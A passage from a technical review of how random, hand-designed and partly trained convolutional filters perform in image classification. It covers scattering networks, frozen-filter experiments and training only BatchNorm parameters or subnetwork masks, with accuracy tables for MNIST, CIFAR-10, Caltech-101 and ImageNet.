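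The number of labels probably matters too. *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models* (2021) analyses how much building an invariance into random features helps a model learn from limited data. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) proves a related result for trained filters. If the contents of an image's P positions are uncorrelated, sharing one filter across them speeds up learning by exactly a factor of P, because every position contributes to training the filter. The filters in the 2011 networks were fixed, so any gain would have to come from training the classifier. Saxe and colleagues did not report how the gap changed with the number of labelled images.

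### From the best input to ordinary images

The theorems identify the best input, but a network that classifies photographs never receives a pure sinusoid. The formula in the proof also gives the response to any other patch, at least under circular convolution. It multiplies the patch's energy at each frequency by the filter's squared amplitude there and adds up the products. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Suppose a patch has zero average brightness and its energy is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency. The example filter's preferred wave then supplies 44% of the response and the slower wave of period 8 supplies 40%, even though the filter's squared amplitude is more than four times larger for the preferred wave.

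Real random filters have similarly broad tuning. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* divided the highest value in each first-layer filter's spectrum by the spectrum's mean, so a flat spectrum would give a ratio of 1. The ratio averaged 1.73 for random filters and 1.99 for filters trained on CIFAR-10 by backpropagation, with standard deviations of about 0.5.

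Different random filters respond most to different frequencies, and these differences largely cancel out across a layer. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) found that a bank of random filters is about equally sensitive to all frequencies, while trained first layers are most sensitive to intermediate ones. The outputs of random filters at neighbouring positions were also almost as correlated as the original pixels. Ten pixels apart, the correlation was still above 0.5, compared with about 0.2 after training.

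It may be more useful for the filter bank to cover a broad range of frequencies than for each unit to be selective. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) tested networks that kept their spatial filters random and learned only how to mix channels. These networks did slightly worse than fully trained ones when the random filters differed between channels. Accuracy fell sharply when every channel used the same nine filters, which the paper attributes to the filters covering the same part of the spectrum.

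Invariance also discards information. Under circular convolution, two patches with the same energy at every frequency give the same response, however different they look. Real networks pool over small areas, so they keep some information about position. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) study a network that convolves, squares and averages over the whole image. They show that sinusoidal filters of any frequency make it invariant to circular shifts, but they see no reason to expect an arbitrary choice of frequencies to be especially useful for recognition. In their CIFAR-10 tests, which used a rectifier instead of squaring, trained weights did considerably better than random ones. A simple whitening of the pixels, which is not invariant to most transformations, did about as well as the trained network in most cases.

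The Caltech-101 results of Jarrett and colleagues support the same conclusion. Replacing the random filters in their single-stage network with Gabor filters, which are short waves designed to select one frequency and orientation, lowered its accuracy from 53.3% to 52.3%. The more selective filters did not help, but contrast normalization, which the theorems do not cover, made a large difference.

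Later work often repeats the explanation with few of these reservations. The lecture slides *Neural networks* present sensitivity to a particular frequency alongside the surprisingly good performance of random filters. *When CNNs Meet Random RNNs* (2020) gives selectivity and invariance as the apparent reason random weights work for object recognition.

The analysis extends partly to other kinds of pooling. *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (Leterme, Polisano and colleagues, 2022) proves that max pooling after Gabor-like filters can be stable under certain shifts, depending on the filter's frequency and orientation. The proof relies on the regular form of these filters, which random weights lack. Extending the analysis to deeper networks is harder, because even if a second-stage unit responds most strongly to a sinusoid in its pooled input feature maps, the image that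 would produce that sinusoid need not be a sinusoid itself.

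## Wavelet scattering networks, whose filters are designed and never learned

Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, made a network of several stages easier to analyse by choosing every filter. His scattering transform is a convolutional network whose filters are wavelets, short waves of set widths and directions, and he could prove how much its output changes when an image shifts or deforms. As in a random-weight network, the filters are not learned from data. But each wavelet measures a scale and an orientation chosen in advance, whereas chance determines which frequencies a random filter responds to.

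### The wavelets

A wavelet is a wave that fades out after a few cycles at most and whose values average to zero. Unlike most random filters, it therefore gives no response on a uniform surface. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, used the Morlet wavelet:

ψ(u) = C₁ (exp(iξ·u) − C₂) exp(−|u|²/2σ²)

Here u is a position in the image, and exp(iξ·u) is a complex wave whose real part is a cosine and whose imaginary part is a sine. The Gaussian factor makes the wave fade with distance. C₂ makes the wavelet's average zero, and C₁ sets its strength. Bruna and Mallat chose σ = 0.85 and |ξ| = 3π/4, so the wave repeats about every 2.7 pixels.

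Stretching this wavelet by factors of two and rotating it to six or eight directions produces all the other filters. A wavelet twice as wide responds to frequencies half as high, and its frequency band is also half as wide. The finest wavelets therefore have the broadest bands, and this breadth protects the transform against deformation.

### What each order recovers

The transform's output is divided into orders. Order 0 is a local average, x∗φ, where x is the image, φ is a Gaussian blur about 2^J pixels wide and ∗ is convolution. The average hardly changes when the image moves by much less than the width of the blur, but it loses edges, stripes and all other fine detail.

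Order 1 recovers some of that detail. The network convolves the image with a wavelet to get x∗ψ, but averaging it directly would give roughly zero, because its positive and negative parts cancel. Rectification solved the same problem in the random networks of 2009. The scattering network instead takes the modulus |x∗ψ| before averaging, which is the square root of the sum of the squared real and imaginary parts. The modulus gives the strength of the wave at each position, regardless of where its crests lie. Its average, |x∗ψ|∗φ, measures how strongly each scale and direction is present in the neighbourhood. Bruna and Mallat show that with suitable wavelets these numbers are equivalent to SIFT descriptors.

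Averaging the strength discards how it varied from place to place. Suppose that one region has steady stripes of strength 1, and that in another the stripes come and go, with strength 2 in half of the region and 0 in the other half. The average is 1 in both. Order 2 tells them apart by treating the map of strengths as a new image and applying a second wavelet to it:

||x∗ψ₁|∗ψ₂|∗φ

The second wavelet gives zero for the steady stripes, whose strength map is flat, and a positive value at the scale of the patches for the intermittent stripes. Mallat's example is a sum of two waves in the band of the same wavelet. If the waves have 20 and 23 cycles across the image, the strength rises and falls three times, and a second wavelet tuned to three cycles detects this variation.

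Order-2 coefficients can also distinguish patches that have the same energy at every frequency, which the square-pooling units in Saxe and colleagues' theorems cannot do under circular convolution. Bruna and Mallat compared a photographed texture with Gaussian noise that had the same power spectrum. They divided the squared distance between the two by the noise's variation from sample to sample, so a ratio of 1 means no detectable difference. The ratio was 1 for order-1 coefficients and 5 for order-2 coefficients.

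A third order adds little. On Caltech-101 photographs with their average brightness removed, Bruna and Mallat measured the share of the image's energy in each order:

| Width of the averaging window | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 76.3% | 21.9% | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| 64 pixels | 26.2% | 57.0% | 14.4% | 1.5% |

A wider window blurs away more detail, leaving more for the higher orders to recover. Most implementations stop at order 2. They also use only pairs in which the second wavelet is coarser than the first, because the strength of a wave varies more slowly than the wave itself. With three scales and eight directions, a greyscale image yields 1 channel of order 0, 24 of order 1 and 192 of order 2, or 217 in total.

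### The two guarantees

Mallat's first guarantee is that, for any image and any shift, the distance between the scattering coefficients of the original and those of the shifted copy tends to zero as the averaging window grows. With a finite window, the coefficients are nearly invariant to shifts much smaller than the window.

He also proved a bound for deformations. Let τ(u) be the distance and direction by which a deformation moves the point at u. Its largest value is ‖τ‖, and ‖∇τ‖ measures how quickly it changes across the image. A plain shift has ‖∇τ‖ = 0, and a uniform 2% stretch has ‖∇τ‖ = 0.02. In the form that Bruna and Mallat give, the scattering coefficients S of the deformed image x′ satisfy

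‖S(x′) − S(x)‖ ≤ C m ‖x‖ (2^(−J) ‖τ‖ + ‖∇τ‖)

where m is the number of orders and C is a constant. They leave out a term for the curvature of the deformation, which is negligible when the deformation is smooth. The theorem establishes that C exists without giving its value, so the bound describes how the change scales and doesn't predict its size for a particular image.

The Fourier modulus, the list of an image's amplitudes at every frequency, does not change when the image shifts, because a shift alters only the phases. But it can change greatly under a small stretch. If a pattern of fine stripes with 100 cycles across the image is stretched by 2%, only 98 cycles fit, and all the energy moves from frequency 100 to frequency 98. The two lists of amplitudes no longer overlap, so the distance between them is as large as for two unrelated waves of the same strength. With a single broad stripe,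 the same stretch moves the frequency from 1 to 0.98, and the list barely changes. Mallat shows that the error grows in proportion to the stretch multiplied by the frequency, so no single constant can bound the ratio of error to stretch at all frequencies.

The stretch affects a wavelet tuned to 100 cycles much less, because the wavelet's band is wide. The band of the Morlet wavelet above has a standard deviation of about 50 cycles, and the stretch lowers the wavelet's response by about 0.2%. The responses of the wavelets tuned to 50 and 200 cycles in the same direction change by at most 2.3% of the largest response. The bands widen in proportion to frequency, so the same stretch has about the same effect at every frequency, and the frequency does not appear in Mallat's bound.

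Widening the window makes the coefficients less sensitive to shifts, but it also makes different images harder to distinguish, since Mallat proves that it can never increase the distance between the coefficients of two images. Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018), in *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, showed what is lost by starting from noise and adjusting its pixels until its scattering coefficients matched those of a 256×256 photograph. With windows of up to 16 pixels, they recovered the picture well. At 32 and 64 pixels, several corners and borders were missing, although the coefficients were almost identical. At 128 pixels, only some textures survived.

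The transform is also non-expansive: the distance between two outputs never exceeds the distance between the two images. Oyallon and Mallat (2014), in *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification*, took this as a guarantee against the instability of trained networks, whose answers can change completely after a tiny alteration to the image. In later experiments that weaken this claim, Oyallon and colleagues put a linear classifier on top of the transform and found small alterations that fooled it. The guarantee covers the transform's outputs, but the classifier can still amplify a small change in them.

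### Digits and textures

Handwritten digits suit the theory, since most of the variation within a class comes from small shifts and deformations. Bruna and Mallat tested the transform on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of digits and 10,000 test images. They used an averaging window of eight pixels, chosen by cross-validation. On top of the coefficients they trained two classifiers. One, a support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel, draws curved boundaries between classes. The other describes each class by its average and its main directions of variation, and assigns an image to the class that fits it best. The error rates below are for whichever of the two did better:

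| Input to the classifier | 300 training images | 5,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 14.5% | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Fourier modulus in local windows | 7.35% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Scattering up to order 1 | 5.7% | 1.6% | 0.62% |
| Scattering up to order 2 | 4.7% | 1.03% | 0.43% |
| Trained convolutional network | 7.18% | 1.52% | 0.53% |

With the full training set, the difference between 0.43% and 0.53% is ten test images. The advantage with 300 training images is more convincing, because the trained network had too few examples to learn good filters. On randomly rotated digits, with 12,000 training images, scattering had an error rate of 4.4%, compared with 8.8% for a convolutional network.

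Bruna and Mallat tested scattering on textures with the CUReT collection, which shows 61 materials in different poses and lighting. They trained on 46 images of each material and averaged over the whole image, because a texture's statistics are the same everywhere and a wider window gives a steadier estimate. The error rate was 0.5% with order 1 and 0.2% with order 2, compared with 1.53% and about 2.4% for the best earlier methods they cite. Their classifier had an error rate of only 1% on plain Fourier spectra, so some of the gain over earlier work came from the classifier, and the error rates on CUReT are so low that the rest is hard to measure. They report no results from a trained convolutional network on this collection.

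### Objects, and wavelets across angles

Objects in photographs vary in ways that the theorems don't cover, such as the difference between two breeds of dog. Oyallon and Mallat first extended the transform to handle rotation better. The first wavelets give each position eight numbers at every scale, one per direction. Rotating the image moves the positions and shifts these numbers along the list of directions. The second set of wavelets therefore filters along this list as well as across the image, and measures how the response varies with angle, much as a corner detector does. Oyallon and Mallat did not average over all angles, because full rotation invariance would discard too much information about objects that usually appear upright.

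They applied nearly the same design to every collection. The final system took the logarithm of the coefficients, used the labels to select the most useful ones, and passed these to a Gaussian SVM. Accuracy rose with each addition:

| Design | Caltech-101 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 59.8% | 72.6% |
| Up to order 2 | 70.0% | 80.3% |
| Up to order 2, with wavelets across angles | 74.5% | 81.5% |
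| The same, with features selected using labels | 79.9% | 82.3% |
| Trained convolutional network | 91.4% | 91.8% |

The trained network in the Caltech-101 column learned its filters on ImageNet because Caltech-101 has too few images to train a network. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images in each of its 100 classes, scattering reached 56.8% and a trained network reached 65.4%. On Caltech-256, a similar but harder dataset than Caltech-101, scattering reached 43.6% and a network trained on ImageNet reached 70.6%.

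Methods that learned features without labels performed about as well as scattering. Their best scores were 82.5% on Caltech-101 and 83.1% on CIFAR-10. Oyallon and Mallat concluded that these methods had captured nothing more powerful than rigid movements and small deformations. Similar scores are weak evidence for this conclusion, because two sets of features can reach the same accuracy while classifying different images correctly.

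Much of the wavelets' reported advantage over random filters comes from the rest of the system. Oyallon and Mallat compare their 79.9% on Caltech-101 with 62.9% for two random stages, and their 82.3% on CIFAR-10 with 53.2% for random filters on the greyscale images. On Caltech-101, selecting features with labels accounts for 5.4 of the 17 points. Wavelets of order 1 alone scored 59.8%, which is lower than the two random stages. In the 2018 experiments, scattering up to order 2 with a linear SVM and no feature selection scored 62.8%, almost the same as the random network. On CIFAR-10, Coates and Ng's Gaussian-noise filters had already reached 73.2% in cross-validation. Before feature selection, the wavelets beat that figure by about eight points, compared with a gap of almost 30 in Oyallon and Mallat's comparison.

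### Learned layers on top of fixed wavelets

If the fixed filters are good enough, a network should be able to keep them and learn only the layers that follow. Oyallon and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, using 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

Their simplest hybrid isolates the mixing of channels. A scattering transform with 16-pixel windows turns a 224×224 photograph into a grid of 14×14 positions, each with 1,251 channels. Three learned layers of 1×1 convolutions then recombine the channels, and only the fully connected layers at the end combine information from different parts of the image. A second hybrid feeds the transform, with eight-pixel windows, into a ten-layer residual network (ResNet), which learns 3×3 filters of its own. For comparison, Oyallon and colleagues also give results for fully trained networks and for a linear classifier on features that nobody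 trained. The accuracies count only the network's first guess:

| Network | What training sets | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random convolutional network | linear classifier | 12.9% |
| Scattering | linear classifier | 17.4% |
| Scattering + 1×1 convolutions | channel mixing, fully connected layers | 57.0% |
| AlexNet | everything | 56.9% |
| Scattering + ResNet-10 | ten upper layers | 68.7% |
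| ResNet-18 | everything | 68.9% |
| ResNet-200 | everything | 78.3% |

The first hybrid matched AlexNet, which had been the leading network six years earlier, in 2012. The hybrid also used batch normalization, which came after AlexNet, so the tie somewhat overstates the wavelets' contribution. The second hybrid came within 0.2 points of a contemporary network with a similar number of weights (12.8 million against 11.7 million). Both were about ten points behind the much larger ResNet-200.

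On CIFAR-10, where the trained competitors were stronger, a hybrid reached 93.1% and the best fully trained network in the comparison 96.0%. The order reversed when labels were scarce. The figures are averages over five random subsets of CIFAR-10, apart from the last column:

| Training images | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering + wide ResNet | 38.9% | 54.7% | 62.0% | 93.1% |
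| Fully trained wide ResNet | 34.7% | 46.5% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

At 1,000 images, the standard errors are between one and two points, so the two are roughly level. With 500 images, the hybrid is clearly ahead, by eight points. On STL-10, with 1,000 labelled images per run, a hybrid scored 76.0% and a trained convolutional network 70.1%, even though the trained network's settings were tuned on 4,000 further images.

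### Where learning makes the difference

These results support the claim that fixed spatial filters can handle the early stages of recognition, and that much of the benefit of learning comes from how a network combines their outputs. The best evidence comes from applying the 1×1 layers trained on ImageNet to Caltech-101. A linear SVM scored 62.8% on the raw scattering coefficients, 76.5% after one learned layer and 82.9% after three. None of these layers combines neighbouring positions, so the gain comes entirely from recombining wavelet responses within 16×16 patches.

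The first of these layers had learned, in part, to make its output less sensitive to small rotations. Oyallon and colleagues found that its weights varied smoothly with the direction of the wavelets, so the layer was averaging over neighbouring directions. When they expressed the weights as a sum of waves over direction and set the smallest 80% of the coefficients to zero, ImageNet accuracy fell by only two points. A designer could have built in at least some of this invariance. The two later layers, which they did not analyse, may do something harder to design by hand.

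The near-tie between the ResNet hybrid and ResNet-18 is weaker evidence, because the hybrid's upper layers also learn spatial filters, which may make up for information that the wavelets handle badly. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean that the first layers of an ordinary ResNet compute anything like a scattering transform. Oyallon and colleagues came closer to testing this on CIFAR-10. They trained a hybrid to 91.4% accuracy, froze its upper layers, and replaced the wavelets with a five-layer convolutional network trained to classify through those frozen layers. The resulting accuracy was within one percentage point of the original. Learned filters can therefore produce features that the upper layers can use, but the experiment trained the new layers for classification and did not check whether they reproduced the scattering coefficients.

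The remaining gap is also a poor measure of what learning contributes, because it depends on the number of labels and reverses when labels are few. Some of the gap may also reflect differences in tuning. Oyallon and colleagues point out that researchers had spent years tuning training procedures for networks that start from pixels, and that the hybrids mostly used those settings unchanged.

A more basic objection is that a scattering network can't show what is possible without knowledge of images, because its designers built that knowledge in by hand. They knew that objects appear at different sizes, that edges have directions, and that small deformations rarely change what a picture shows. Oyallon and Mallat accept this description and call their wavelets geometric priors. The choice of wavelets also has some support from learning, since the first layer of the trained AlexNet contains similar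 filters. Oyallon and colleagues give this similarity as one reason for combining scattering with learning.

The designed filters do contain prior knowledge, but that knowledge is compact. One formula generates the filters for digits, textures and photographs, and only a few settings, such as the width of the window, change between them. ImageNet results give a rough estimate of how much this knowledge helps. With a linear classifier, wavelets beat the random filters of a similar network by 4.5 points, while learned layers on top of the same wavelets added almost 40.

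## Which parts of a large image classifier have to be learned

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested how many layers of an ImageNet network can stay random. They fixed the first n layers of an eight-layer near-copy of AlexNet at random weights and trained the remaining layers on 1.28 million labelled photographs. With every layer trained, the network's first guess was right 57.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes. Accuracy dropped quickly with one random layer, dropped again with two, and was close to chance with three or more.

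On Caltech-101, networks with two random stages had come within three percentage points of the accuracy of networks with trained stages. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the gap was small because the trained networks overfit the small dataset. Their own network had enough data to avoid most overfitting. Increasing its training set from 1,000 to 1,300 images per class raised its accuracy by only about one percentage point.

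The near-chance scores don't show that three random layers destroy the information in a photograph, because the training loss never converged and the upper layers failed to fit even the training images. The same architecture also stayed at chance when every layer was trained on only 100 images per class, although it reached 38.4% with 250. In the comparison by Oyallon and colleagues, a linear classifier on a random convolutional network scored 12.9% on ImageNet. Yosinski and colleagues warn that other layer sizes and initialization details might give much better results. Their experiment also predates the 2015 rule for scaling random weights, without which a signal can shrink or grow at every layer.

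The results for the first two layers are more informative, because the same study includes a good control. Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet into two random halves of 500 classes each, trained a network on one half, froze its first layers and trained new upper layers on the other half. Freezing one or two layers barely lowered accuracy. These layers therefore have to learn something that random weights lack, but it doesn't have to be specific to the classes. Freezing layers further up lowered accuracy even when both rounds of training used the same classes, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other. So part of the accuracy lost with fixed middle layers comes from freezing them, whatever their weights are.

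### Random filters at different depths

Depth also separates random from learned filters on the much smaller images of CIFAR-10. Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared networks with one, two and three convolutional layers, choosing the filter size and number of channels by cross-validation:

| Filters | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
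|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.5% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| Learned | 68.1% | 83.3% | 89.3% |

Learning the filters gains only 1.6 points with one layer but 14.5 with three, because the third layer adds six points to the trained network and almost nothing to the one with random filters.

The random networks had some trained parameters below the classifier. Gilbert and colleagues trained a multiplier and an offset for each channel, as part of batch normalization, so that they would not have to tune the scale of the filters. In *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks*, Xue and Roshan (2018) suspected that more than the last layer had been trained, because random versions of standard networks scored lower in their own tests.

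Xue and Roshan's design trains only a linear classifier. With one layer of 100,000 random 5×5 filters, it reached 76.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding a second layer lowered this to 70.1%. The classifier had about a million weights for the ten classes, so the result depends on the large number of random features as well as on the filters themselves. The second layer was unusual because each of its filters received only one channel from the first layer, so no weights, random or learned, combined the channels before the classifier.

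### Spatial filtering and channel mixing

An ordinary convolution filters the image and combines its channels in a single step. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3×3 filters has 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights, all of which are involved in both operations. When Yosinski and colleagues froze such a layer at random values, they therefore froze both. A depthwise-separable convolution first filters each channel on its own, in the depthwise step, and then mixes the channels with a 1×1 convolution. Experimenters can freeze either step and train the other.

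*Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* compares training only the channel mixing with training only the filters, in ResNets with nine 3×3 depthwise filters per channel. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, training only the mixing worked nearly as well as training everything, while training only the filters did far worse. Part of this gap comes from the number of weights trained. With 64 channels, the filters have 5,184 weights and the mixing step has 36,864. The paper acknowledges this imbalance but notes that an ordinary convolution has it too.

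Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, explain why random filters can do so well here. Convolution is linear, so filtering a feature map with several filters and adding up the results with weights is the same as filtering it once with the weighted sum of the filters. Suppose that the useful filter is the edge detector (1, −1), and the network has only the random filters (0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.8). A 1×1 convolution with weights 5 and −5 combines them into

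5 × (0.4, 0.6) − 5 × (0.2, 0.8) = (1, −1)

The network has learned an edge detector without changing either filter.

Two filters are enough here because the target has two weights. A 3×3 filter has nine weights, and nine random filters are linearly independent with probability 1, so some combination of them gives any 3×3 filter exactly. The ResNets had nine random filters for every channel. If no nonlinearity comes between the filtering and mixing steps, freezing those filters does not limit what a layer can compute, because the mixing step can learn any spatial filter by combining them. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence that a classifier does not need learned spatial filters.

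Sharing nine random filters across all channels lowered accuracy sharply, even though combinations of them can also produce any 3×3 filter. Their overlap in frequency may be only part of the reason, since gradient descent may also struggle to find the right combinations. In the example above, the two random filters are similar, so combining them into a filter with modest values takes large weights of opposite sign.

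ConvMixer, the other architecture in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, is a better test because it gives each channel a single 8×8 filter, and the following 1×1 convolution can only rescale and add the filters' outputs. ConvMixers with random filters still came close to fully trained ones at every depth tested, including on ImageNet.

Such a network can still imitate a learned filter by using several channels. An earlier mixing step can copy roughly the same feature map into many channels, each with a different random filter, and the next mixing step can add up the filtered copies with suitable weights. The nonlinearities in between make the imitation approximate, and it uses up channels that could have carried something else. The need for extra channels would explain why Gavrikov and Keuper found that, as networks with frozen random filters grew wider, they became more accurate on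 CIFAR-10 and, in the separable ResNets, closed the gap to full training.

The network needs some spatial filtering, learned or not. When *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* replaced the random filters with box filters, which average all the pixels they cover, accuracy fell further than with nine shared filters. With identity filters, which copy one pixel and ignore its neighbours, accuracy collapsed.

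The random filters also worked for unscrambling images, a task that seems to depend on moving information around the image. The pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way, and networks that learned only channel mixing restored the originals nearly as well as fully trained ones. Random filters already pass information between neighbouring positions, and the learned mixing apparently selects what is useful.

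### Sixteen edge filters

Instead of using random filters, a designer can choose the fixed filters deliberately. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-defined Filters*, built a version of ResNet18 whose only spatial filters are 16 hand-picked 3×3 edge detectors. Each channel uses one of these filters, assigned in a fixed order. The network learns its 1×1 convolutions and classifier during training, and has 13% as many trainable weights as ResNet18.

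Starting from scratch on six collections, the two networks scored:

| Collection | Training images | 16 fixed edge filters | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 2,020 | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| Flowers | 2,040 | 80.7% | 73.4% |
| Birds | 5,994 | 53.0% | 58.5% |
| Aircraft | 6,667 | 75.5% | 73.3% |
| Cars | 8,144 | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 92.2% | 94.3% |

The fixed filters have their largest advantage on the two smallest training sets, much as wavelets did, though the birds do not fit this pattern. The network with fixed filters also had far fewer weights that could overfit, so to isolate the effect of the filters, Linse and colleagues repeated the flower experiment with 16 frozen random filters. Accuracy was 74.0%, almost seven points lower than with frozen edge filters. The initial choice of filters mattered far more in this network than training them, which gave 74.5% from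 a random start and 80.1% from edge filters.

Blurring the feature maps mattered just as much. ResNet18 has three shortcut connections that discard every other pixel in each direction, and Linse and colleagues added a blur before this step. It raised the accuracy of their edge-filter network on flowers from 72.4%, slightly below ResNet18's 73.4%, to 80.7%. The same blur raised ResNet18 only to 74.4%, apparently because ordinary learned filters can compensate for the lost pixels in a way that a single fixed filter per channel cannot. Linse and colleagues did not test the design on ImageNet.

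### Eight filters from a trained network

The best ImageNet result with frozen filters comes from ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a convolutional network whose main blocks use 7×7 depthwise filters. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, report 82.8% accuracy for the ordinary trained network and 82.7% with every depthwise filter frozen to one of eight patterns. Both figures are averages over three runs, and the difference is about the size of the variation between runs.

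Babaiee and colleagues extracted these eight patterns from trained networks, rather than generating them at random or choosing them in advance, after noticing that millions of learned depthwise filters fall into a few groups. They call the eight "master key filters" because they suspect that depthwise filters tend towards one universal set, whatever the images, the architecture or the depth of the layer. They used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and rebuild it, to reduce each filter to a single number and produce a range of candidate patterns. They then replaced the filters of a trained ConvNeXt with the closest candidates and removed the least important candidates one by one, with little loss of accuracy until eight were left.

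The frozen network inherited more than the eight patterns from earlier training. A fully trained network determined which pattern each of the frozen network's 6,624 depthwise filters would use. The other weights started from a network already trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and were then trained for 300 epochs. They include the convolutions that reduce the resolution between blocks, which also combine neighbouring positions. The experiment therefore shows that a network needs very little variety in its depthwise filters, but not that it could have reached 82.7% without spatial filters being learned at some stage.

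Lindeberg and colleagues then replaced the eight patterns with mathematical idealizations: a Gaussian blur, a sharpening filter, and six filters that blur the image slightly and then measure differences in brightness across or down it. With these frozen in place, the network scored 82.5%. The filters therefore have a simple description, although the researchers fitted their widths to the learned patterns. The most common type was the plain blur, which accounted for 4,176 of the 6,624 filters.

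The rest of the network still has to adapt to the simpler filters. When Lindeberg and colleagues inserted the idealized filters into a trained network without retraining it, accuracy was only 65.7%, even after they rescaled and shifted each filter to match the one it replaced.

### Rescaling and deleting random weights

A network can also learn a good deal while every convolutional weight, including those that mix channels, stays random. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained only the multiplier γ and offset β that batch normalization applies to each channel after standardizing it. They report surprisingly high performance given how little the network can change. In a layer of 3×3 filters with 64 channels in and out, training adjusts 128 numbers and leaves 36,864 weights random.

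The scale γ and offset β can change how much a filter's response matters, but not what the filter responds to. After normalization, a channel x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the rectifier outputs max(0, γx + β). If γ is 1 and β is −3, and the responses are roughly Gaussian, only about one position in 700 gives a positive output, so the channel is almost switched off. A negative β closer to zero makes the channel respond only to strong matches, as the threshold did in Coates and Ng's encoder. If γ is zero and β is not positive, the channel is off everywhere. Frankle and colleagues found that training disabled about a third of the random features.

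Gilbert and colleagues also trained these two numbers per channel in their CIFAR-10 networks with random filters. The 74.8% accuracy they got with three layers therefore came from random filters that training could amplify, suppress or switch off.

Deleting individual weights allows much finer control than switching off whole channels. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan et al., 2019) searched a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights for a subnetwork that classified ImageNet well. The search algorithm, edge-popup, gives every connection a score and uses only the highest-scoring connections in each layer. Gradient descent on labelled images adjusts the scores but not the weights. The resulting subnetwork was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and just as accurate.

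The random 3×3 filter from the worked example at the start of the report shows how this is possible. Deleting five of its nine weights leaves the others exactly as they were drawn:

```
original filter       after deletion

-0.5   0.2   0.6      -0.5   0     0.6
 0.3  -0.6  -0.1       0     0     0
-0.4  -0.3   0.4      -0.4   0     0.4
```

Deletion alone has turned a poor edge detector into a fairly good one. The column sums change from −0.6, −0.7 and 0.9 to −0.9, 0 and 1.0. On the image that is dark on the left and bright on the right, the response along each row is now 0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.1. On a uniform bright surface, the response is 0.1, compared with −0.4 before.

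In what Ramanujan and colleagues call an "untrained subnetwork", the values of the weights are untrained, but the choice of connections is learned from labels. That choice can hold a lot of information, since there are about 2^571 ways to keep half of the 576 weights in a filter that covers 64 channels. As the random network becomes wider and deeper, it contains more subnetworks, and the accuracy of the best one found approaches that of a network with learned weights. This is good evidence that the weights need not take particular values, but it does not show that a network can classify ImageNet without learning.

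### Regularities in learned weights

Even if many different sets of weights work equally well, the first layers of trained networks share a preference for intermediate spatial frequencies, which random filter banks lack. Chowers and Weiss found that the energy profile of the first-layer filters, meaning their sensitivity to each frequency, was very similar across trained networks, even when the architecture and training images differed.

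The same profile appeared when Chowers and Weiss trained a network on random labels. Such labels contain no information about the objects in the images, so the profile cannot depend on learning to recognize them. It could come from the statistics of the images and the way gradient descent works. To test this, they analysed simple convolutional networks without nonlinearities and derived a formula for the profile training should produce. The formula also fitted real networks very well, whether their labels were true or random.

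This is consistent with how the first layers behave on ImageNet. Yosinski and colleagues moved these layers between random halves of the ImageNet classes, which contain many similar categories, and lost almost no accuracy. Replacing the layers with random weights lowered accuracy. The first layer seems to learn largely which frequencies to emphasize in photographs, and it learns much the same profile from different collections of photographs.

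*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) extends the search for regularities to later layers. In a network with the usual random initialization, the weights entering a unit are independent and have the same variance, so no direction in the space of inputs is special. In the rainbow model, a trained unit's weights are still a random draw, but from a distribution that training has shaped. If g is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1 and C is a layer's learned covariance matrix, the weights in the Gaussian version of the model are

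w = C^½ g

The unit's response to an input x is then w·x = g·(C^½ x). The layer behaves like a learned step that stretches the input along useful directions and shrinks it along others, followed by random filters. For example, if C is diagonal with entries 4 and 0, every unit gives the first input channel a random weight with standard deviation 2 and ignores the second.

Weight covariances measured in trained networks are typically low-rank, so the weights vary along far fewer directions than the input has. Each layer therefore discards most input directions and expands the rest into many random features. In the Gaussian model, the covariances completely determine the network's output, so new weights drawn at random with the same covariances should work equally well if the layers are wide enough.

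The Gaussian model appears too restrictive to describe every trained network, but it holds approximately for architectures with more built-in structure, such as scattering networks that keep fixed wavelets and learn only how to combine channels. These networks learn no spatial filters, so they don't show whether the model holds for learned spatial filters. Where the model holds, the eigenvectors of the covariance matrices are the learned features, and the exact weights of any one unit are largely random.

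## Texture synthesis with random filters

Generating a texture may not require any learned weights, whereas every network that classified ImageNet well had learned something, even if only which random weights to remove. A texture is an image whose local statistics are the same everywhere, such as a photograph of gravel, bark or a brick wall. Two patches of gravel contain different stones but a similar mixture of sizes, colours and edges. Texture synthesis generates new images of the same texture from one such photograph, called the exemplar.

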